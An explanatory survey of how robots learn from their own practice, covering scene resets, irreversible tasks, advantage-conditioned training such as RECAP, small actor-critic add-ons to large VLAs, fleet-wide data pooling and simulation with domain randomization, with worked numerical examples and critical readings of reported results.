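Resetting a robot involves both the arm and the objects. The arm is easy to reset because a scripted movement can return it to its starting pose after every attempt. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that this step alone raised one policy's success rate by 25 percentage points in simulation when the objects were reset after every four tasks. The policy had learned from demonstrations that nearly all began in the same pose, and it did badly when it started from other poses.

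Scripts can also move objects if their positions are predictable. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a coding agent restores the scene by running a series of such scripts. For difficult tasks, it can position the robot to start just before the hardest part, such as inserting a pin.

Objects scatter during training if nobody puts them back. Wu and colleagues trained policies on 16 simulated tasks that involved placing an object on a plate or other receptacle. The policy OpenVLA reached 65% success with a full reset before every task, 37% with a reset every four tasks, and 0% with a reset every 32 tasks. Objects drifted out of the arm's reach, after which every attempt failed and the policy had nothing to learn from.

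A fixture can keep some fallen objects within a robot's reach. In Shaik and Venkataraman's *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a simulated arm moved objects to targets near a table's edge. As the targets got closer to the edge, the share of attempts that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. A shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, cut this share to zero, even though objects left the table just as often.

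Another approach is to train the robot to put the objects back, either with a second policy or as an extra task for the first one. Wu and colleagues tried the extra task and found it no better than occasional scheduled resets, because putting an object back was as hard to learn as the original task and the robot could still knock things out of reach while practising. They got better results by checking after each task whether an object had left the table or the arm's reach, and resetting the scene only if one had. This raised another policy's score from 14% to 64% and made the best use of a fixed number of resets. On a real robot, a person would still have to fetch the object, but only when the arm could no longer reach it.

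One task can also reset the scene for another. For example, taking a cube out of a bowl lets the robot try putting it in again, and both attempts provide training data. In *RADAR* (2026), a vision-language model plans each task together with its reverse. If the task succeeds but the reverse fails, the system keeps the first recording and discards the second, and the scene is not reset.

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed starting scene. They argue that a robot able to reset any scene would already have much of the skill it is supposed to learn. Instead, a VLM looks at the table and identifies which tasks from a prepared list are possible. The system then favours tasks with low success over the last 20 attempts, so a task with a 40% success rate is chosen six times as often as one with 90%. The VLM judges the result by comparing images from before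 and after the attempt.

Across eight real tasks, the success rate, independently judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. One run completed 456 attempts in six hours without human reward labels, but a person had to fix the scene 30 times, about once every 12 minutes. If all those fixes were necessary and came at random, the robot would have had only about a 3% chance of completing 50 attempts in a row without one. One person could plausibly look after several such robots, but none of them could run unattended overnight.

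Perfect resets also have a drawback. Wu and colleagues found that policies trained with a reset every four tasks handled unfamiliar object positions and task sequences better than policies that always started from a tidy table. Some disorder during training is therefore useful, as long as the robot can still reach everything.

### Tasks that nobody can undo

Cutting, pouring and breaking are hard to reset with any of these methods, though to different degrees. No second policy can rejoin a sliced cucumber, so a person or a feeding machine has to supply a new one. Each attempt at cracking an egg likewise uses up an egg. After a successful pour, the robot can pour the water back, but a spill requires a cloth and fresh water. Plates are similar, because the robot can put them back unless it breaks them. Weak policies fail more often, so they need the most human help, even on tasks that look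 easy to reset when a skilled person demonstrates them.

Shaik and Venkataraman simulated several other permanent changes, including scattered grains, bent wire, torn cloth and a box taped shut before its contents went in. They tested methods for learning without resets and methods for avoiding danger, and all of them got stuck more often as mistakes became harder to reverse. A safeguard that took over before an irreversible mistake worked mainly where the robot could still steer away. Such a safeguard could prevent a spill, but it doesn't help with cutting, because correct cuts are permanent too.

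Researchers can sometimes choose a reversible version of a task. Guo and colleagues had their robot draw circles on a whiteboard and, as a separate task, erase marks with a tissue. A robot that did both well could reset the scene itself between drawing attempts, which it couldn't do if it drew on paper.

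## Updating a robot's policy from its own trials

Success checks and resets give a robot a supply of scored attempts. The training procedure then has to turn them into a better policy.

### Where copying stops

A policy that has only copied demonstrations is weakest just after a mistake. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far left on the mug, the camera view differs slightly from anything in the recordings, so the next movement is a little worse and takes the robot further from familiar views. Skilled operators rarely fumble, so their recordings contain few examples of recovery. The problem is worst in long tasks. If a policy has a 1% chance each second of a slip it can't recover from, it will finish a 20-second task 82% of the time but a 200-second task only 13% of the time.

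Copying also limits the robot when nothing goes wrong, because a policy that copies an operator's pauses and second tries will be slow too. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) place this problem in the last millimetre of precise tasks, where demonstrations are often noisy or inconsistent.

Interventions fill some of the gaps because they respond to mistakes the robot actually makes. But Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) argue in *π∗0.6* that corrections alone won't fix everything, because taking control disrupts the attempt, even experts correct unevenly, and corrections do little for overall speed. To become faster than its operators, a robot has to try its own movements and learn which ones worked better.

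### How RECAP uses good and bad attempts

Amin and colleagues work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, which published their method, RECAP, in November 2025. It trains all of π∗0.6, a VLA that combines a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model with an 860-million-parameter network for generating movements. The company first trains the VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of the target task. After that, each round has three steps:

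1. Robots attempt the task. People label each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes take control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the *value function*, trains on all the recordings of the task so far and learns to predict how far each moment is from success.
3. The VLA trains on the same recordings, with an extra input that marks whether each movement turned out better than expected.

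The value function is trained to predict the negative of the number of steps left until success. Dividing by the length of the task's longest episode puts this target between −1 and 0, where 0 means the task is done. Failed attempts end with a large penalty, so a low value can mean either that much work remains or that failure is likely. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a similar model to predict the remaining steps, but only on successful demonstrations.

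RECAP then calculates an advantage for each movement by looking 50 steps ahead, which is one second on these robots:

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + value after them − value before them

Every step has a small negative reward, so taking longer lowers the total. Suppose the longest mug-hanging episode lasts 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps. The reward for one second is then −50 ÷ 1,000 = −0.05. If the value rises from −0.40 to −0.30 during that second, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.30 + 0.40 = +0.05. Leaving aside the risk of failure, the robot had eight seconds of work left and now has six, so it did two seconds' work in one. If the mug slips and the value falls to −0.60 instead, the advantage is −0.25.

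RECAP gives each second of an attempt its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives the whole attempt one. A successful attempt can therefore include movements with a negative advantage, and a failed one movements worth repeating. RECAP also doesn't need several attempts from an identical starting scene.

If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the VLA receives the text "Advantage: positive" alongside the recording, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from new attempts counts as positive, rather than setting it at zero. For folding T-shirts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they counted only about 10% as positive. They mark all human corrections as positive, assuming that experts correct well. During deployment, the robot's input always includes "Advantage: positive".

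A small example shows why this changes the robot's behaviour. Suppose the policy grasps a mug by the handle 30% of the time and by the rim 70% of the time. If 80% of handle grasps and 20% of rim grasps earn the positive marker, then:

share of handle grasps, given "positive" = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

The VLA has only learned to copy, but with the positive marker it produces a better mix of behaviour than the recordings contain. The software can amplify this shift when it generates a movement. In this example, applying the shift twice would raise the share of handle grasps to 87%. Amin and colleagues use amplification sparingly because strong settings can make the motions too aggressive.

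By the same arithmetic, a grasp that the policy never tries keeps a probability of zero, whatever its advantage would have been. RECAP relies on the policy's randomness and on human corrections to introduce new movements, and Amin and colleagues list better exploration as future work.

Each round also restarts from the original pretrained model instead of the previous round's policy, which Amin and colleagues found helps prevent drift. Progress therefore carries over through the growing set of recordings, as each improved policy adds better attempts.

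### Why the usual RL update fits badly

GRPO and PPO, an older related method, change a policy by comparing the probabilities it gives an action before and after an update. A language model outputs these probabilities directly, one for each token. π∗0.6 instead generates continuous movements by *flow matching*, which adjusts random numbers in several steps until they form a movement, and the network doesn't readily provide the probability of that movement. GRPO and PPO also work best with fresh attempts after every few updates, and robots can't supply them that quickly.

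Amin and colleagues compared the approaches on T-shirt folding, using the same robot data for each. For PPO, they approximated the missing probabilities and had to keep each update very small. Training was stable, but they had difficulty improving on the starting policy. Advantage-weighted regression, which gives more weight to copying actions with a high advantage, reached a reasonable success rate, but its policies were much slower. RECAP completed far more shirts per hour than either. PPO wasn't designed to learn mostly from other policies' data, but training on real robots requires this.

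Researchers can work around the missing probabilities. The Zioneer Robot Team's *Z-1* (2026) applies GRPO to π0.5, an earlier flow-based VLA from Physical Intelligence, by adding randomness to the generation steps so that the program can calculate their probabilities. On 24 simulated household tasks, this raised average success from 67.4% to 80.6%. But the method saves time by copying the simulator's state partway through an attempt and trying several continuations from that point. A robot working with real objects, such as a half-folded shirt, can't copy their state this way.

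### Shirts, espresso and boxes

Physical Intelligence tested RECAP on two-armed robots with three cameras. It measured success rate and throughput (successful completions per hour). The gains below are relative to π∗0.6 after training on demonstrations of the same task.

| Task and time limit | Attempts collected | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts, 200 s | 300 without corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput up about 50%, success above 90% after one round |
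| Fold varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts, 500 s | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Make a double espresso, 200 s | 414 without corrections, 429 with, in one round | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assemble, label and stack a box, 600 s | 600 without corrections, 360 with, in each of two rounds | Throughput about doubled, roughly 90% success at both folding and labelling |

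These are small amounts of data by the standards of software agents. If every attempt ran to its time limit, a round of T-shirt folding would take about 17 robot-hours and a round of box assembly 160, not counting resets.

Much of the gain in throughput must have come from speed. If practice cuts failures from 20% to 10%, successes rise by only an eighth, so doubling the throughput also requires each attempt to take about 44% less time. Working faster can also raise the success rate, since most of the remaining failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time.

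Progress was uneven across the two rounds and differed between the two tasks. For boxes, throughput fell after the first round, then rose well above its starting level after the second. For T-shirts, the first round brought the success rate close to its maximum, and the second mainly made the robot faster. Two rounds are too few to show whether gains compound.

Practice can also remove a specific fault. Amin and colleagues laid out a T-shirt in a position from which the policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time under a strict criterion that required the collar to face up. The main text attributes this result to RL without any interventions, but the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment, so it is uncertain how much the robot learned from its own attempts alone.

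Outside the measured tests, π∗0.6 made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory. The espresso run is good evidence of endurance, but Amin and colleagues don't report the number of drinks or failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

RECAP automates learning from experience far more than collecting it. People still recorded demonstrations, judged each attempt on several measures of quality, reset the scenes, repaired the robots and chose the tasks. They also corrected the robot in about half of the espresso attempts and more than a third of the box attempts. The T-shirt experiment used no corrections, partly because the robot had become nearly as fast as the person who would have made them.

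### Smaller networks and shorter practice

Retraining a VLA with billions of parameters is a slow way to correct millimetre-scale errors in a movement. An older approach trains a much smaller policy directly on the robot. HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo and three colleagues described in 2025, takes this approach and has a person correct the robot as it practises.

Systems of this kind train two networks. The *critic* predicts how much reward will follow an action, and the *actor* learns to choose actions with high predicted reward. Both train repeatedly on a shared store of demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts. Reusing data is essential because every attempt takes robot time. Xu and colleagues say that hours of robot time are enough for such systems to learn tasks that involve careful contact between objects. However, the small policy usually learns its movements from scratch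 and lacks the broad skills of a VLA.

RL-100 makes robots reliable by training them in three stages, which one of its developers describes in *Real‑World Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, 2025). Training starts with human demonstrations and continues with several rounds on stored attempts. A short period of live practice then removes rare failures and raises the success rate from about 95% to above 99%. The robots succeeded in all 900 test attempts across seven tasks, including 250 in a row on one task. An orange-juicing robot also worked in a shopping mall for seven hours without a failure.

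If every test attempt had the same chance of failing, 900 successes in a row would put that chance below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. No result for π∗0.6 is nearly as reliable, but the tasks differ, and Lei says that cluttered scenes, hidden objects and changing layouts still need to be tested. Lei also says that resets and recovery remain bottlenecks.

RL Token combines a small actor and critic with a large VLA. Xu and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, first adapt the VLA, π0.6, to a task with a few demonstrations. They also train a network to compress the VLA's internal representation of the scene into a short list of numbers, the RL token. A decoder has to reconstruct the full representation from the token, so the token must keep most of the information. They then freeze the VLA and train only the actor and critic. The VLA proposes a movement, and the actor edits it. A penalty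 for large edits keeps the search close to movements that already make sense.

Xu and colleagues tried this on fitting screws, fastening zip ties, and plugging in chargers and Ethernet cables. After minutes to a few hours of practice, the robots did the hardest part of these tasks up to three times as fast. The success rate on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. On some tasks the policy became faster than expert human operators, which it couldn't have done by copying them. A person still labelled every attempt and could intervene.

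FIND, the system from Fang and colleagues that chooses its next task according to how the last attempt left the objects on the table, also freezes its VLA, π0.5. It trains a small network to add limited corrections to the VLA's movements. A gate applies a correction only when the critic predicts that it will help, and otherwise the robot follows the VLA unchanged. Success rose much less without the gate, and also when the system stopped favouring the tasks it did worst at.

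FIND shows how much practice still depends on the starting policy. A person had to fix the scene 30 times, and 28 of those cases involved an object in an awkward pose or objects stuck together. The VLA had seen few such situations in its demonstrations and had little ability to recover from them. Practice could refine what the VLA already did, but it didn't teach the VLA these recoveries. Fang and colleagues state that their method assumes a policy with some competence at every task in its list.

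### Whether practice carries over

Practice would be much more useful if training a robot on one task also improved its performance on others. There is better evidence that the gains carry over to the same task under changed conditions, which is a weaker form of transfer.

*ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly. The experiments started from π0.5 and gave it one or two rounds of practice, each with only 20 attempts per task and a person making corrections. Evo-RL is an existing method that, like RECAP, alternates between collecting attempts and retraining. ExToken adds a way to make the attempts more varied. The table gives success rates on a real robot, each from 20 attempts.

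| Task and training | Usual conditions | New object | New background | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding clothes, before practice | 75% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| Folding clothes, Evo-RL | 90% | 70% | 80% | 65% |
| Folding clothes, ExToken | 95% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Wiping a table, before practice | 70% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Wiping a table, Evo-RL | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Wiping a table, ExToken | 95% | 85% | 90% | 90% |

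The gain from practice did not shrink under any of the changes for wiping, but for folding with Evo-RL it fell from 15 points to between 5 and 10. Each attempt counts for 5 points, so the difference between the two tasks may be luck, but practice helped in every column.

Kong and colleagues attribute ExToken's advantage to the variety of the robot's attempts. During ordinary RL, a policy's attempts grow more alike, so it learns less from each one. In simulation, the most varied 512 of 1,024 attempts trained a policy about as well as the full set. ExToken groups demonstrations by similar behaviour and has the robot practise in the style of each group. Lei's results are consistent with this explanation, with success averaging 92.5% across four kinds of changed conditions without retraining.

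There is less evidence that practice on one task improves performance on another. RECAP produces a separate specialist for each task, and Amin and colleagues don't test whether practice with shirts helps with boxes. RL Token trains a new actor and critic for each task while the shared VLA stays frozen, which protects the robot's other skills but can't improve them. FIND trains one correction network on all eight of its tasks, so the rise in average success could consist of eight separate improvements.

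A different approach is to transfer the ability to learn. In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) used RL to improve a policy on six simulated tasks and recorded its attempts in order as it improved. They then trained a memory network on these histories to predict the next action from earlier attempts and their rewards. On a new task, the robot's weights stay fixed, and only its memory of what it has tried changes.

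Average success on the six training tasks rose from 48.6% to 66.2%. On six tasks that weren't in the training histories, it rose from 53.3% to 60.6%, a gain about two-fifths as large. Some of these six tasks were similar to training tasks, however. For example, one was to place an object to the right of another, and the training set included placing it to the left.

Tests on a real arm were smaller. With starfruit, success was 40% for the original VLA, 27% on the new policy's first attempt and 67% on its fourth, with 15 runs at each stage. In another test, the robot was told to put a power adapter "into the plate", but there were two plates and only the reward showed which was right. Success rose after the first attempt, which suggests that the policy was using the reward and not just getting more familiar with the scene, though choosing between two plates is far simpler than learning to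 fold a shirt.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) present a later, more general Physical Intelligence model in *π0.7*. According to Shi and colleagues, people can steer it with language, pictures of intermediate goals and information about how an episode should go. RECAP's positive marker is a simple input of the same kind. Better steering could help one model do many tasks, but whether practising one task improves the others is a separate question. To answer it, researchers would have to let a policy practise folding shirts, then compare its success at assembling boxes with that of an otherwise identical policy that had not practised folding shirts.

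## Pooling experience across many robots

A robot that packs one phone box every four minutes makes about 100 attempts in a seven-hour day. A fault that occurs once in 60 attempts appears once or twice in that time, which gives the training procedure very few examples to learn from. If 100 robots run the same policy, the fault appears about every two and a half minutes.

### The fleet loop

Every robot in the fleet runs a copy of one policy. When an attempt ends, the robot uploads its recording to a shared store. A central computer, the learner, keeps training the policy on samples from the store and regularly publishes new weights. Each robot loads them between attempts, so that each recording comes from only one version of the policy.

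The robot maker AGIBOT introduced such a loop for VLAs in January 2026. In *SOP*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a system that works with any training method that learns from recordings. They tried it with RECAP and with HG-DAgger, in which a person takes over when the policy is about to fail and the policy learns to copy the corrections. A single policy learned to fold cloth, assemble boxes and restock shelves.

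The learner has to decide how much of each training batch to take from new attempts and how much from old demonstrations. SOP gives every task an equal share of the batch. Within a task, it compares the policy's recent training error, or loss, on the two kinds of data:

share of new data = exp(*a* × loss on new data) ÷ [exp(*a* × loss on new data) + exp(loss on old data)]

The factor *a* is greater than 1, which favours new data. If *a* is 2 and both losses are 0.5, the learner takes 62% of the task's samples from new attempts. Once the policy has learned from these attempts and their loss falls to 0.2, their share falls to 48%. Fixed limits keep the share between 20% and 80%.

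AGIBOT's *SOP* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares three small fleets. The last column multiplies the time by the number of robots.

| Robots | Success after 3 hours | Time to reach 80% success | Robot-hours to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 174 minutes | 2.9 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 127 minutes | 4.2 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 72 minutes | 4.8 |

Four robots reached 80% only 2.4 times as fast as one and used 65% more robot time, so Pan and colleagues somewhat overstate the result when they call this scaling near-linear. But the four robots also reached a higher success rate by the end. AGIBOT thinks that using several robots keeps the policy from overfitting to the peculiarities of one machine. According to its summary, the fleets transmitted the same total amount of data. That would support AGIBOT's view, but the summary doesn't explain how one robot could send as much data as four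 in the same three hours.

In the same experiments, three hours of practice improved performance by about 30%, while 80 more hours of pretraining data improved it by only 4%. But the starting policy still mattered a lot, since policies with less pretraining ended up worse even after practice.

### Why pooled recordings are hard to learn from

Two larger projects followed. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy with 16 two-armed robots, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) used up to 96. AGIBOT worked on the first with the Shanghai Innovation Institute and on the second with Tsinghua University and the company Infinigence AI.

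Recordings go out of date as the policy changes. Cursor can train its coding model almost entirely on fresh data, but robot attempts are too expensive to discard. In Wang and colleagues' practice stage, around half of each batch came from earlier recordings made by people or older policies. The loop itself added little delay. A typical attempt reached the learner in 41 seconds, and new weights reached a robot in 38 seconds.

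Rewards are also sparse. A five-minute attempt at brewing tea contains 9,000 control steps and receives one reward at the end. Tasks also differ in length. The four longest of Wang and colleagues' eight tasks made up 81% of the stored hours, so a learner that sampled the stored hours evenly would get little data from the other four.

Even robots of the same model behave differently. Yu and colleagues started with a stool-assembly policy that succeeded 63% of the time, then trained it on corrections from one robot. On two other robots of the same model, the retrained policy succeeded less than 2% of the time. With corrections from eight robots, the success rate was 80%. The single robot's corrections also came from one workplace and one operator, so the policy may have overfitted to the robot, the workplace or the operator.

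### Sixteen robots and eight tasks

Wang and colleagues' system, Learning While Deploying (LWD), started with 652.5 hours of recordings. Just over half were expert demonstrations. Another 128 hours were successes and failures from earlier policies, and 188 hours came from people deliberately exploring ways to fail. LWD trained on these recordings before its fleet of 16 robots practised for four hours, which added about 60 robot-hours.

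Four tasks involved restocking groceries, and the others were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. LWD learns from all of them with a critic that estimates the value of one-second movements. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, discounted by 0.01% for each control step until success. A certain success has a value of about 0.41 if it is five minutes away and about 0.58 if it is three minutes away, so the critic gives a movement a higher value if it makes success sooner or more likely.

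The critic learns to value a movement as any reward earned during it plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. But the store may contain many continuations from similar situations, some clumsy and some skilful. Suppose the robot has just picked up a teapot, and the critic values seven recorded next movements at 0.2 and three at 0.8. The average, 0.38, is the value for a robot that keeps choosing among old recordings at random. Taking the maximum over every possible movement would be too optimistic, because the critic may overrate untried movements.

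*Distributional Implicit Value Learning* (DIVL) trains another network to predict the spread of values for recorded movements, then uses a percentile of that spread as the situation's value. In the teapot example, the situation is worth 0.2 at the 60th percentile and 0.8 at the 90th. Wang and colleagues started from the 60th percentile when training on the store and from the 90th during fleet practice. In both stages, they lowered the percentile when the spread was wide, which makes uncertain estimates more conservative.

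Looking one movement ahead passes the reward for a success back to earlier movements one at a time, and a five-minute attempt contains about 300 one-second movements. For long tasks in the store, LWD looks ten movements ahead. During practice it goes back to one, partly because a longer stretch could mix the policy's movements with a person's corrections.

The policy then has to use what the critic has learned. The critic can indicate how a small change to a movement, such as tilting the teapot further, would affect its value. However, tracing that effect back through all the steps of flow matching is slow and unstable. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (QAM) starts with the critic's preferred change to the finished movement. It works backwards along the generation steps of a frozen copy of the original policy and calculates a small correction for each one. The policy then trains on these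 corrections separately. In theory, the resulting policy follows this rule:

new probability of a movement ∝ original probability × exp(value ÷ 2)

If two movements are equally likely under the original policy and have values of 0.8 and 0.2, the probability of the better one rises from 50% to 57%. These small shifts can add up over a long attempt, which contains hundreds of movements. As with RECAP, a movement that the original policy would never produce still has a probability of zero.

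Wang and colleagues compared LWD with three other ways of training the same starting model:

| Training | Fleet practice | Four grocery tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | none | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| HG-DAgger | about 60 robot-hours | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| RECAP | two rounds of about 60 robot-hours | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| LWD, stored data only | none | 97% | 79% | 88% |
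| LWD with practice | about 60 robot-hours | 99% | 91% | 95% |

The 95% is an average score, not the share of attempts that succeeded. On the long tasks, trained evaluators gave each step 1 point for success, half a point for a small flaw or one retry, and 0 for failure. If each step either succeeded or failed, independently of the others, a 91% score would mean completing a five-step task 62% of the time and an eight-step task 47% of the time. The true completion rate may be much higher, since a retry lowers the score by half a point without ending the attempt.

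The comparison with HG-DAgger and RECAP also favours LWD, because neither trained on the 316 stored hours of old attempts and deliberate failures. The last two rows are better evidence for fleet practice. They differ by 12 points on the long tasks, and the practice that produced this gain amounted to 9% of the stored data. DIVL seems to have contributed much of the gain, since a version that estimated a single value instead of a spread of values rose only from 72% to 78%.

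Operators could take control during practice, and the store recorded their movements alongside the policy's. Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the 60 hours came from operators, so it is unclear how much the fleet learned from its own behaviour.

### Learning without new corrections

Yu and colleagues' *Collective Experience Learning* (CEL) lets robots practise without expert demonstrations or corrections. People still prepared the policies beforehand, first with demonstrations and then with corrections across several robots, which raised average success on five tasks from 36% to 81%. During the practice that followed, operators only labelled each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene, and average success rose to 97%.

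Their algorithm, failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning (FERT), uses failures to decide which successes to copy:

1. The learner keeps recent successful attempts in a shared store. It never copies movements from failed attempts.
2. When an attempt fails, the learner takes up to three seconds of it, ending just before the recorded end.
3. It searches the successful attempts for moments with similar camera images and joint positions, allowing for differences in speed. It selects the ten closest matches and adds about a second before and after each.
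4. It gives movements in these segments a higher priority, and the policy trains on stored movements in proportion to their priority.

Suppose a robot's box lid keeps toppling over. FERT finds moments when other robots held the lid at a similar angle and went on to close the box, then has the policy practise copying them. The priority changes as follows:

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the movement inside a retrieved segment

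A new movement starts with a priority of 0.5. This rises to 1.44 if the movement lies entirely inside a retrieved segment and falls to 0.44 if it lies outside. The policy is then about three times as likely to train on a movement inside a segment as on one outside. The priority fades unless similar failures keep occurring.

FERT needs no critic, but it depends on some robot having already succeeded at the difficult step and on the learner copying the right successes. With 16 robots packing phones, FERT raised the policy from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the learner instead sampled successful movements evenly, the policy fell to 64.2%. Several other changes to the settings, including updating the robots' weights too often, also left it below its starting level.

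### What more robots add

Yu and colleagues tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. Within each task, each robot collected data for the same amount of time, regardless of fleet size. The table shows success rates before FERT and after training with fleets of different sizes.

| Task | Before | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
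| Arrange flowers | 98.3% | – | 96.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | – | – | – |
| Fold a T-shirt | 85.8% | – | 83.3% | 94.2% | 98.3% | – | – | – |
| Plug in a charger and put a phone away | 60.0% | 40.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | – | – | – |
| Assemble a stool | 81.7% | – | – | 75.0% | 92.5% | 93.3% | – | – |
| Pack a phone | 79.2% | – | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

In all five tasks, the smallest fleet ended up performing worse than the starting policy, though for flowers and T-shirts the difference could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets don't collect enough varied successes to match their failures. A company with four robots therefore can't assume it will get a smaller version of the 96-robot result.

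Success at phone packing improved less as the fleet grew. Going from 8 to 16 robots added 16 percentage points, while going from 32 to 64 added 2.5. Some flattening is unavoidable near 100%, so the failure rate is more informative. It fell from 29% with 8 robots to 13% with 16, 7.5% with 32 and 1.7% with 96. Each halving required more additional robots than the one before, so returns per robot-hour diminished. The results for the three largest fleets are close, with nine, six and two failures in 120 trials each. These were separate runs from the same starting policy, so they measure the effect of fleet size and can't show whether gains compound over successive rounds.

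The design also can't separate the effects of more data and more varied data. A larger fleet makes more attempts, on more machines and in more workplaces, and has a larger store of successes to search. Yu and colleagues used one training process for every four robots, and each process stored up to 350,000 frames, or about 100 phone-packing attempts. Four robots would therefore have a store of about 100 successes, and 96 robots about 2,400. Running 16 robots for six times as long, with the same size of store as the 96, would be a useful comparison. If the 16 did as well, quantity would explain the gain. The stool policy that failed after learning from one robot suggests that variety matters too.

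Human corrections remain far more efficient per attempt. Yu and colleagues also trained a single robot to pack phones with their version of RL Token, the method that adds a small actor and critic to a frozen VLA. The robot reached 85% after about 40 attempts, with a person controlling it for about 40% of the data. FERT needed 16 robots to do about as well, but it can keep using more robots without needing more experts to steer them.

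Large fleets also have to tolerate faults. During the 96-robot run, some part of the fleet broke down every 22 minutes on average, usually because of a computing or network problem. The other robots carried on, so the fleet lost only 1.3% of robot time to faults. Waiting for slower robots would have lost far more. Yu and colleagues estimated that the fleet would have collected only a third as much data if every policy update had waited for each robot to finish an attempt.

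### Whether deployment supplies its own data

AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), a summary of the LWD project, describes the loop as a "data flywheel", in which deployed robots supply the data that improves them. In a stronger, commercial version of this claim, better robots also attract more customers, whose robots supply more data.

The experiments support the technical part. Robots recorded their own successes and failures, and sharing these recordings improved the policy on every machine. In CEL, even robots that had contributed nothing improved. Wang and colleagues cite earlier fleets that shared attempts at grasping and other short tasks. These projects are new in using large pretrained VLAs on tasks that last several minutes.

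The robots in CEL and LWD share less experience than the word "fleet" might suggest. All 96 robots in CEL were the same model and worked at one site, and each task had its own policy. LWD trained one policy on eight tasks, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with eight separate policies. Neither project shows that practice on one task, such as making tea, helps a robot with another, such as packing shoes.

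None of the three projects includes a paying customer's site. For SOP, AGIBOT took robots to places that were not in the pretraining data, but it names no customer. The LWD summary says that larger fleets will generate data from homes, stores and factories in future. So far, "deployment" has mostly meant running robots on tasks that the researchers set up for training and evaluation. AGIBOT and its partners also supplied the robots, so the results can't show that better performance leads to more robots being deployed.

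Uploading data and handling failures would be harder at customers' sites. Each phone-packing attempt takes up 1.58 gigabytes, so uploading one every four minutes requires about 53 megabits per second for each robot. AGIBOT's test site had a dedicated link. Failed attempts could also damage a customer's goods, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that LWD doesn't explicitly model safety.

Someone also has to judge each attempt and clean up after it. Cursor's users give feedback as they work, but a shopkeeper who has to pick up a dropped carton might not report it. In the 96-robot run, the robots completed about 24 attempts a minute, and an operator had to label each one. The robots stopped for an hour when the operators went to lunch.

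## Practising in simulators and learned world models

A simulator gives robot learning most of the advantages that make learning fast in software. It stores the position of every object, so it can restore a scene exactly and check, for example, whether a mug is on a hook by reading the mug's coordinates. Simulated robots can therefore practise without people to label their attempts or reset the scene. The simulator can also run thousands of copies of the scene at once.

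Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, had a virtual copy of its robot try to walk millions of times. According to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get*, the company said this gave it years of simulated practice in a few hours. A simulator that produces one year of practice in three hours matches the output of about 2,900 physical robots running nonstop.

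Making many attempts in a simulator can also make up for a poor starting policy. *WCM* (Fei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with a version of OpenVLA that succeeded in 0.8% of simulated attempts. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, practice raised this to 98.7%, or 73.5% when the scenes, instructions or starting positions differed from those in training. A real arm making one attempt a minute would initially have succeeded about once every two hours. For tests on real robots, Fei and colleagues switched to methods such as RECAP, which reuse stored attempts.

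Even an inaccurate simulator can be useful. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) distinguishes digital twins from crude sandboxes. A digital twin must match the real system closely enough for a policy trained in it to transfer. Engineers use a sandbox only to check that their code for data collection, training and evaluation works, and then discard the policy.

### Training under many versions of physics

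Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of lecture notes, describes the cause of the sim-to-real gap with two functions:

next simulated state = *f*sim(state, action, settings)

next real state = *f*real(state, action)

The gap arises wherever the two functions give different results. Engineers can try to measure every setting, such as mass, or they can use *domain randomization*, which means varying the settings between attempts so that the policy has to work under many versions of the physics.

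Suppose a gripper lifts a 300-gram mug between two fingers. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons. A policy that practises only at this setting may learn to press with 3 newtons, and it will drop the mug if the real coefficient is 0.4, which requires 3.7 newtons. If the coefficient varies between 0.3 and 0.8 during training, the policy can learn to press with about 5 newtons, which is enough throughout that range. But the extra force might crush a paper cup. A policy that remembers the last few moments can do better by starting gently and tightening its grip when the mug slips.

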